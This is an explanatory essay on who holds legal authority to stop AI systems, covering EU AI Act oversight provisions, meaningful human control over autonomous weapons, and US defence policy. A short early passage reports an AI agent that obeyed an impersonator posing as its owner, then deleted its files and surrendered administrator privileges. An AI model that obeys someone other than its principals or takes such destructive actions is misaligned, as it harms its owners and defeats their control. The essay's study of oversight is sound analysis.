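# Legal authority to halt AI systems: meaningful human control and enforceable human override

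## What separates a human reviewer from a person with authority to stop an AI system?

A person with legal authority to halt an AI system can order others to stop it, and the law requires them to obey. A human reviewer checks the system's outputs and accepts or rejects them. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to sort applications, score risks and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. Many laws and policies call for a person to monitor these systems, but rules on who may switch them off are much rarer. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding provision on stopping in only seven.

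A hypothetical benefits office shows the difference. The office pays housing support and uses a system that scores every claim for likely fraud. A high score puts the claim on hold, and a benefits officer then reviews the file and may reject the score and release the money. After some weeks, the officer notices that almost everyone who has recently moved house gets a high score, and that nearly all of them turn out to be honest. The officer can keep releasing these payments one by one but cannot take the scoring system out of use. Colleagues, who may not have noticed the pattern, keep withholding money from other people who have recently moved.

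Under EU law, the software company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The officer is an overseer, the person whose job is to watch the system or review its outputs.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A human is in the loop when a person must act, usually by approving, before an output takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts on its own while a person watches and may intervene. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it. A European Commission expert group used all three phrases in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, though usage varies. The guidelines' definition of "on the loop", which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, also includes human intervention at the design stage. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*,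 Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguished three arrangements within "in the loop" alone: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction between people and the system.

The benefits officer is in the loop because a held claim stays on hold until the officer decides. If the system cut off payments automatically and the office sent the officer a daily list, the officer would be on the loop. Nguyen (2026) writes in *Who May Command?* that "Human-in-the-loop describes a position," and neither position establishes whether the officer may switch the system off. "In command" comes closer to describing authority, since it includes a choice about whether to use the system, but it doesn't specify who makes that choice or whether anyone has to respect it.

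*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells an anecdote from the researcher Antonio Aloisi about an airline whose algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. Staff stood at the gate to help the passengers left over. They gave the two free seats to the first two names on the waiting list, whatever anyone's circumstances. The procedure allowed nothing else, so having staff there made no difference to who flew.

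### Ability, permission, power, duty and protection

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, gives a fuller definition of human oversight, in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). But a person may be "able" to intervene in one sense and not in others.

The simplest kind of power to stop an AI system is physical or technical ability, such as having a password, a switch or a plug within reach. It requires no right. In a case Perez reports, a stranger changed their display name to match that of the owner of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) and told the agent to shut down. The agent shut down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges.

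Permission means no rule forbids the act. In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called this a privilege, and many writers now call it a liberty. In the terms of *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), a person has a liberty when nobody else holds a claim that they refrain. A liberty alone does not oblige anyone else to do anything. American workers, for instance, may refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but the plant can keep running without them.

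Authority to stop an AI system is a legal power, which is the capacity to change, by a deliberate act, what other people are bound or free to do. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) gives the transfer of ownership as an example. When someone with this power says "stop," the technicians are no longer free to run the system, whereas the same word from a reviewer without the power is a request. California's rule for oil refineries, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, makes this distinction. According to Perez, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

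A person with the power to stop a system is still free to do nothing unless they also have a duty to act. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, a train driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped on an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Every one of those riders was able and allowed to stop the escalator, but none was specifically responsible for doing so.

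The last element is protection for the person who acts. In Hohfeld's scheme, a person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change their legal position. An officer would have an immunity if the employer had no power to dismiss anyone for halting a system in good faith, so that a dismissal would be void. A weaker rule gives the employer a duty to pay compensation but leaves the dismissal valid, so the officer still loses the job. Without either rule, a person who has the power to stop a system has a good reason never to use it.

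For the benefits officer the answers depend on how much there is to stop.

| | One fraud score | The whole scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes: the case software lets the officer release the money | No: technicians and the software company hold the switches |
| Permission | Yes | No |
| Legal power | Yes: the release commits the office to pay | No: the officer can only ask |
| Duty | Yes: to review every claim on hold | At most, to report a problem |
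| Protection | Depends on employment law and office rules | Depends on the same rules, with more at stake |

*Meaningful human control* is the usual name for the demand that people influence and understand a system well enough to answer for what it does. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that a person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. An office would break the first half of this rule if it gave the officer final authority over the system but no data on how it performs across all claims, and the second half if it blamed the officer for the pattern in the scores.

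Perez tried to measure how often the authority to stop an AI system is missing, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies separately coded 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand, and 1,213 remained after cases in which AI was incidental were removed. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of the 632 cases and technical in the other 126.

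That split is less certain than it looks. The coding rules classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and the two models' answers on feasibility matched in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the disagreements. The pattern also reverses for systems that act with little supervision, where authority was the missing element in 14% of cases. The figure was 92% for economic harms, the category that best fits a wrongly withheld benefit, though the deepfake convention probably inflates that figure too.

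### One output, one system, or all supply

An override rejects, changes or reverses a single output, while a suspension takes the whole system out of use for a time. A bar goes further by prohibiting the system's supply or development altogether, which affects customers and copies that no single office controls. A stop order is a binding instruction from a court or public authority that imposes a suspension or a bar.

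Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can "disregard, override or reverse" an output and can interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets both as requiring "causal power", meaning the ability to actually influence what the system does. But Perez points out that the Act does not settle who may order a halt or on what evidence. A benefits officer could therefore have a stop button but be under instructions never to press it.

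A human reviewer can override any number of an AI system's individual outputs without suspending the system. For years American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions. A judge could depart from any one score. Critics documented the program's inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants litigated over it, but according to Perez, no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw the tool as a whole, and its use continued.

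The head of the benefits office could probably take the fraud score out of use, since an organisation can ordinarily stop using a tool if its contract allows. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system when they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty falls on the office as an organisation, so the office has to work out who can authorise the suspension.

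A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act, could intervene from outside. If the system breaks the Act's rules and presents a risk, Article 79 says the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most, and must act itself if the company does not. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers persistent formal failings such as missing documentation. A court could also find the system unlawful. If the score runs on a general-purpose AI model, Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which would affect every product that depends on it.

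The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind, including the stop button and the office's duty to suspend, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific instrument that confers a power to halt a running system, so an American benefits office would have to rely on the general powers of courts and agencies, its own rules and its contract with the supplier.

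### What a rule on stopping has to settle

An arrangement for stopping an AI system needs to do more than name the person who decides. Perez divides any such arrangement into four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Older industries add practical questions about speed, downtime, and restarting.

In the benefits office, it is hard to judge when there is enough evidence to suspend the score. Chemical plants set thresholds in advance, so that a pressure reading above a certain level triggers a shutdown without debate. The office could likewise suspend the score when, for example, officers reject more than a third of the holds in a month. Without a threshold, an officer has only an impression from their own cases, and a manager can always ask for more proof. It also matters whose knowledge counts, because the claimants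 who have moved house may see the pattern before anyone in the office does.

How quickly a dangerous activity can be stopped depends heavily on who holds the power to stop it. A US labour inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the workplace, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to act. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when there is no time to sue. Aviation regulators can act even faster. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash in 2019, before anyone had established the cause, and the other main regulators had already acted by then.

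Halting a system also requires a plan for the period when it is off. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so the law on such plants requires trained operators and a set shutdown sequence. If an office switches off a fraud score, someone must decide whether claims on hold are paid, checked manually, or left on hold. A suspension that froze every payment would hurt the people it was meant to help. A halted system is in a "safe state" when it does no further harm and work can continue by other means.

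Restarting a system also needs a rule. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, and the Boeing 787 before it, it set no return date but let airlines fly the planes again once they had made the required repairs. If the software company could send an update and switch the fraud score back on by itself, the suspension would last only as long as the company wished. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

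### Control as a property of the institution

Control therefore seems to belong more to the office than to the reviewer. Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, treats it as "an institutional condition" in the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). In Sidney's view, the responsible person or body needs the relevant information, authority over the particular function, and the practical and technical means to intervene, and must keep all three as systems and suppliers change. Sidney's Institutional Authority Test builds on this idea and has six parts: authority, intervention authority, accountability, runtime governance (control while the system is operating), coordination, and public legitimacy.

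Sidney treats authority and intervention authority separately. On a natural reading, the benefits office has authority because the law puts it in charge of housing support, but it may still lack intervention authority if only the software company can turn the score off. Sidney allows authority to be spread across several bodies, provided that someone can trace a path from evidence to decision to enforceable action. In the example, the path breaks after the first step because the officer's evidence does not lead to a decision.

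Sidney calls the process that opens such gaps "authority drift", the gradual transfer of practical decision power to AI systems or outside suppliers without any explicit decision to surrender control. In the benefits office, the supplier could adjust the threshold in a routine update, the office could cut the time for each review, and the one employee who understood the scores could leave. After three years, the officer who signs the decisions would have much less power over them, even though the written procedure would be the same.

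In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), Sidney asks government agencies to give someone an explicit right to halt or narrow a system's use without first going through layers of legal and procurement review, to keep records of who approved what, and to write access to logs and rights of intervention into their contracts. The emphasis on contracts seems right, since a buyer that has signed away the power to stop a system cannot delegate that power to anyone. Sidney told Imminent that there are very few cases of institutions stopping a system they had bought, and named the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, which a court found unlawful in 2020.

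Tom Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, proposes three tests instead of six: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick, a UK government department's chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that an override button does not provide control if people poorly understand it, the organisation discourages its use, or nobody can press it in time. The reviewer needs "genuine permission and practical power". So far this is close to Sidney. Contestability adds the claimant, who may not know that a score played any part in the decision, and who needs notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge it. A benefits office with excellent internal lines of command that sent its claimants unexplained letters would do well on Crick's first two tests and fail the third.

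Sidney's "public legitimacy" may be meant to cover some of the same issues. It also responds to Nguyen's worry about the whole subject, that a dictatorship can keep its AI systems under perfect human command. A test of control alone can show whether a person can stop a machine, but not whether that person should have that power.

### The case for ordinary review

The officer at the desk is still useful. Review is easy to set up because it needs no new authority and no change to the contract. It corrects single errors, often on the same day, for people who may need the money by the end of the week. It also gives the claimant a person to talk to. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles that a human can fill in an automated process, including correcting mistakes, justifying the decision, answering for it, and respecting the dignity of the person it affects.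 An officer with no power over the scoring system can do much of this. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) goes further and argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around a system than on the link between one overseer and one machine. On that view, the officer's conversations with claimants and colleagues would be part of the safeguard.

There are also decent reasons not to let every reviewer stop the system. Some might misuse that power, as some train passengers do with alarms. One British operator recorded 219 malicious uses in a single year. Even an honest officer can be wrong about a pattern in their own cases, and suspending the score affects thousands of claims, including those of people it was serving well enough.

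But the more cases an error affects, the more work review takes. If the system is wrong about everyone who moves house, reviewers have to make the same correction hundreds of times, and each claimant has to wait for it. Review also works only if reviewers notice the mistakes, and they may not because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. A rule like the refinery's could keep the benefits of review without giving every officer the power to stop the system. Any officer could recommend suspension, and a named manager with the power to order it would have to answer within a fixed number of days.

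## What does meaningful human control require, and is it binding for weapons?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons. Article 36, a small British campaign group, used it in a 2013 paper on UK policy towards weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, that requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. In a briefing for a 2014 UN meeting of experts, the group argued that international law already assumed that people control when, where and how they use weapons. Few governments had seen a need to state this explicitly while most weapons still needed a person to aim them.

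The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took the phrase "meaningful human control" from Article 36 and built a theory on it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, though later writers sometimes credit them with coining it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also writes that the phrase was invented in the political and legal debate on autonomous weapons.

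The word "meaningful" rules out token involvement. Article 36's 2014 briefing described a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, since the weapon doesn't fire until they press the button, but they have no real say over what it does.

Support for the principle grew quickly. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It was harder to agree on what the principle required. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed requirements in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, a network of academics), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a Washington think tank), and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also published lists. *The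 End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares all four.

| Proposal | What it requires | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack and time to deliberate | Yes, with a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack |
| CNAS, 2015 | Informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators | No |
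| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement and accountability | Yes, where there is still time |
| ICRC, 2017 | Predictability, an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on targets, area and duration | Yes, together with supervision |

Three of the four lists include some ability to halt an attack. None specifies who has the legal power to order the halt, or what happens to an operator who uses the abort switch against a superior's wishes.

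### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that policy-makers had adopted the principle of meaningful human control without a theory of it, so nobody could derive regulations or rules for design from it. They looked for a theory in the work of the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked what sort of control makes a person morally responsible for an action. Fischer and Ravizza's answer was "guidance control", which requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own.

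Someone with severe agoraphobia may accept that they should go out and help an injured person in the street but be unable to do it, because their decision-making doesn't respond to a reason they recognise. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. We wouldn't hold either person fully responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two halves of guidance control into conditions that the machine and the people around it have to meet.

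*Tracking* is the condition that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets it if it would have behaved differently, in the right way, had the facts or the reasons been different. The philosophers borrow this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results, but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

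Suppose a commander wants a weapon to hold fire if there are children at the target. The weapon tracks that reason only if it would detect children when they were there, not report them when they weren't, and hold fire when it detects them. A long record of lawful strikes is weak evidence of this, since there may have been no children at any of the targets.

The people whose reasons count can be designers, legislators or policy-makers, and need not include the operator. A driverless car that obeys the speed limit while its passenger wants to go faster can be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the rules a public authority has set for everyone on the road.

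*Tracing* is the condition that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, responsibility often traces back to several people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let them act as they should in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, responsibility moves back to them.

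At least one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but feel no responsibility for its use, which they regard as the commanders' business. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends any misuse, and the organisation has all the necessary knowledge, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person both understands its limits and expects to answer for what it does.

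### A drone and a car

To satisfy tracking, an autonomous drone that an army sends into a town to attack enemy fighters would have to tell fighters from civilians, including civilians who only appear to be taking part in the fighting. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that existing robots could not do this in a setting as disorderly as a battlefield. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, and DiNapoli can easily imagine an AI system that weighs such factors faster and more accurately than people do. Whether a particular drone can do so now would have to be tested in conditions like those of the town.

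Tracing is also demanding. The philosophers cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to know before using such a weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, how well its operators were trained, and whether the staff could deactivate it at once if conditions changed. An official procedure can require a general to assess all of this without giving them the knowledge or time to do it.

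Now suppose the army restricts the same drone to attacking tanks in an empty stretch of desert for a few hours. The commander has trained with it and knows where it fails. Both conditions could now be met even though nobody approves each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Peter Asaro, a philosopher and campaigner who insists that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They are closer to Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons can provide enough control in advance. But they think he is too confident in the existing procedures, because a commander can follow every step and still misunderstand the weapon.

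Their civilian case is a car that steers and brakes by itself. The reasons it has to track are the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions among road users. A car that handles cyclists badly fails the tracking condition on an ordinary street but might meet it in a separate lane without cyclists, so a road engineer can sometimes bring a car under control without changing its software. Tracing depends on whether the driver, or someone at the manufacturer, understands what the car can't do and accepts responsibility for it. In 2016 a driver died when a car in autonomous mode mistook the side of a white truck for sky. The car failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to the truck. If the driver also believed the car could detect trucks, then the driver didn't satisfy the tracing condition, though someone else might have. Better training and licensing might help in such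 cases, as might research into whether drivers who have been idle for an hour are able and motivated to take over.

Neither condition requires a stop button, so the desert drone could satisfy both with its radio link cut, as long as its limits were set properly beforehand. A stop button adds to a person's control only if that person can tell when to use it. The car has a working brake pedal, but a driver who doesn't know about the problem with white trucks has no reason to press it until it is too late.

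Under this theory, an unlawful attack can also be under meaningful human control. A commander who chooses a weapon for an unlawful attack because it cannot comply with the law of war meets both conditions, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

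For the purpose of stopping a system, the larger omission is authority. Tracing finds a person who understands and is answerable, but that person might be an engineer with no right to withdraw the product. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), came closer to the problem when they converted the theory into four properties for engineers to aim at:

- People specify in advance the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within them.
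- The humans and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the task, their surroundings and each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The property about responsibility matters most here. If an engineer knows about the white trucks and could send out a correction, but the employer forbids it, the engineer has the ability to act but not the authority. Blaming that engineer for the next crash would violate this property. Blaming a driver who had the authority to brake but only half a second to do it would also violate it.

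A company could perversely satisfy this property by giving nobody much authority and then holding nobody responsible. The requirement for explicit links to responsible people partly prevents this. Still, these are design goals from a philosophy paper, and they give an engineer or driver no legal claim against an employer who ignores them.

### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

Many critics think no court or army could apply the phrase "meaningful human control". Brian Cox, a specialist in the law of war, complained in 2022 that it is "not adequately precise" as a limit on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, report the same worry from several governments and from the scholar Jonathan Kwik, who pointed to the phrase's ambiguity and the lack of a unifying theory. Their paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI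 System Lifecycle*, grew out of NATO research and lists some of the rival terms. Control may be "meaningful", "appropriate", "sufficient" or "substantive", and some terms replace "control" with "judgment", "involvement", "supervision" or "agency". Diplomats have also begun to discuss "nominal" human control, where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no real influence.

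An earlier NATO team tried to reduce the ambiguity by dividing control into six dimensions: the person's freedom to choose among possible actions, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Each is a matter of degree. This helps a designer, who can see, for example, that an operator has plenty of information but only two seconds to use it. It helps a judge less, because the scheme sets no level below which control stops being meaningful.

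The usual reply is that law is full of vague standards that work. Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argued in 2016 that the imprecision of meaningful human control is a strength, and DiNapoli takes up the argument. Negligence law expects people to behave as a reasonable person would, without listing what a reasonable person does in each situation. Courts have applied that standard to so many accidents that lawyers can often predict the result. The law of war uses similar phrases when it requires armies to take "all feasible precautions" to spare civilians and bans weapons that cause "superfluous injury". Charlie Trumbull, a law professor whom DiNapoli quotes, adds that some ambiguity may suit states with advanced militaries, because it leaves them discretion while later practice fills in the meaning.

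This reply shows that a vague rule can become law, but the comparison with negligence is weaker than it looks. "Reasonable care" got its meaning because injured people sued, both sides produced evidence, and judges gave reasons that bound later courts. People injured by an autonomous weapon will seldom have a court that can hear them, and the evidence about the weapon will usually be secret. Trumbull relies instead on the practice of states, so the armies bound by the rule would do much of the interpreting. An army could then deploy whatever it liked and call the result meaningful control. Precise wording wouldn't solve this by itself, but a vague standard especially needs someone independent to apply it.

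No definition will end disagreement about which reasons a weapon must track to be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept their whole theory and still disagree about this.

### What binds armed forces now

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. These duties bind the people and states that use a weapon, however much of the attack is automated. But no general treaty requires meaningful human control by name, and UNESCO's principle that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems comes from a non-binding recommendation.

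The U.S. Department of Defense has its own rule, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive to November 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

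The United States chose the word "judgment" deliberately. In a working paper for the UN talks in August 2018, it explained that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon. A commander might do so by deciding to activate a defensive gun in a certain area for a certain time. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) notes that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

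The January 2023 text of the directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, which must give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator may not choose new targets itself. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

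Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the weapons go into the field. Certain defensive weapons whose operators can supervise them and end an engagement are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive's fairly detailed rules cover the ability to stop a weapon. An operator should have a switch and know how to use it, and the weapon should stop by itself when it exceeds its set limits. The legal power to order a stop comes from outside the directive, mainly from military command, since a commander can order a unit to cease fire whatever weapon it is using. The directive gives no court or outside regulator that power. It is also an internal policy, so the department that must follow it can rewrite it.

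On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions needed adjusting but not replacing. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, so a newer text may have replaced the January 2023 wording.

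*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also barred companies from disabling AI models that the armed forces have deployed, after a dispute between the Pentagon and a supplier over military use. One argument for the ban is that a commander could lose people if software stopped working during an operation. But the ban also prevents the company, which may understand the model best, from shutting it down, so the military's own arrangements for stopping it become more important.

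Congress could turn the policy into statute, which a later secretary of defense could not revise without Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from June 2026, would add a section on autonomous weapons to the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Its opening statement of policy is "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, and the safeguards follow.

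### DiNapoli's case for a control requirement

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to go further and explicitly require meaningful human control wherever it uses AI in targeting. DiNapoli argues in part that the directive covers too little, because it applies to weapon systems but not to unarmed platforms or software that is not itself a weapon. At a demonstration in 2020, the US Army linked three such programs. TITAN gathered and combined sensor data, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Michael Meier, another Army lawyer, pointed out that the directive governs none of the three.

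Israel's Gospel system, which recommends targets to human analysts, is a similar case. In earlier conflicts the Israeli military often ran out of good targets, but with AI it has been able to produce new ones faster than it can attack them. A person is still involved between each recommendation and the strike, so a rule about weapons that fire without an operator does not cover Gospel. Yet much of the decision about whom to attack may already have been made by the time the analyst sees a name or an address.

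DiNapoli also wants the department to stop talking about loops, because people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The term sets no minimum for involvement, so an operator asleep at the controls still counts as in the loop. Focusing on operators can also draw attention away from designers. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. DiNapoli's most basic objection is that talking about loops means starting with the machine and then fitting people around it, although war is a human activity.

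As an alternative to the idea of a human in the loop, DiNapoli proposes that control is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this by designing and testing a system, operating it, or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. A father in a park might let his own four-year-old run ahead because he has spent years teaching her to stop at the road, but stay within reach of a neighbour's child. Similarly, an army might let a thoroughly tested system act with little supervision and watch an unfamiliar one closely.

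The Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, shows how much meaningful human control can depend on design. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as close to the limit of what people can react to. DiNapoli thinks the gun can be under meaningful control even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers have decided in advance what counts as a threat and testers have checked that the gun applies their rules.

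Unlike three of the four earlier lists, DiNapoli's definition does not require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli argues that this requirement would be too narrow and would conflict with current practice, since at least thirty states use weapons with defensive functions that react too quickly for a person to intervene. Boardman and McNeish add that live supervision may fail because an enemy jams communications, there are too many systems for the available staff, or the information is too complex for anyone to follow. In those cases, they think control exercised beforehand, including conditions under which the weapon must abort, may be the only feasible kind.

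This seems right about individual shots but less convincing about whole systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whose research DiNapoli cites for the thirty states, observed that the human controllers of defensive weapons may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement but can still shut the weapon down afterwards. DiNapoli compares supervising a swarm of drones to making popcorn, where a person cannot control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. That person has the power to suspend but not to override. A definition could drop the requirement to intervene in every attack and still require that someone be able to take the weapon out of action. Existing practice gives little reason to omit this second requirement.

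DiNapoli considers the objection that human control is already an illusion because machines handle more data than anyone can check. DiNapoli answers that a conductor need not play every instrument in the orchestra. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an analyst who receives a list of targets drawn from millions of intercepted messages may be unable to spot a wrong entry without an independent source of information. Others argue that the United States must automate to keep up with its rivals. DiNapoli replies that the same reasoning would justify abolishing every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

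The claim that control "ensures accountability" is harder to accept. In DiNapoli's example, a commander tells a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was wrong, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, it may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, perhaps it lies with those who trained the operators. This last case is very close to the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which the people who know the machine's limits are not the people who expect to answer for it. Spreading control over many stages gives an investigator more places to look, but someone still has to assign responsibility before the weapon goes into use.

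DiNapoli's reason for keeping people involved goes beyond legal compliance. In another hypothetical, an autonomous drone follows a group of fighters through a crowded city, waits until they enter a quieter street, and fires, killing several civilians, a number the law may permit. One block further on, there would have been no civilians. A human might have waited, but a drone with stricter instructions might have too, so the example supports tighter rules of engagement about as well as it supports a human decision-maker.

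American diplomats have consistently rejected "control" as an international standard, and instead talk about ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. DiNapoli finds this position hard to understand, since a state can only ensure this through some form of control, and the Defense Department's testing, training and supervision are already forms of control. If the United States accepted the term, it could help define it.

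### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has been ratified by 128 countries. They could agree on a duty to maintain human control, a ban on weapons that lack it, procedural duties such as legal reviews, or a combination of these. Austria proposed a ban in 2018. Versions of the expert group's working draft, known as the rolling text, from 2024 and 2025 used the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", which the United States resists. They also listed practical measures, such as limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its use.

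UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. In August, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the decisive conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

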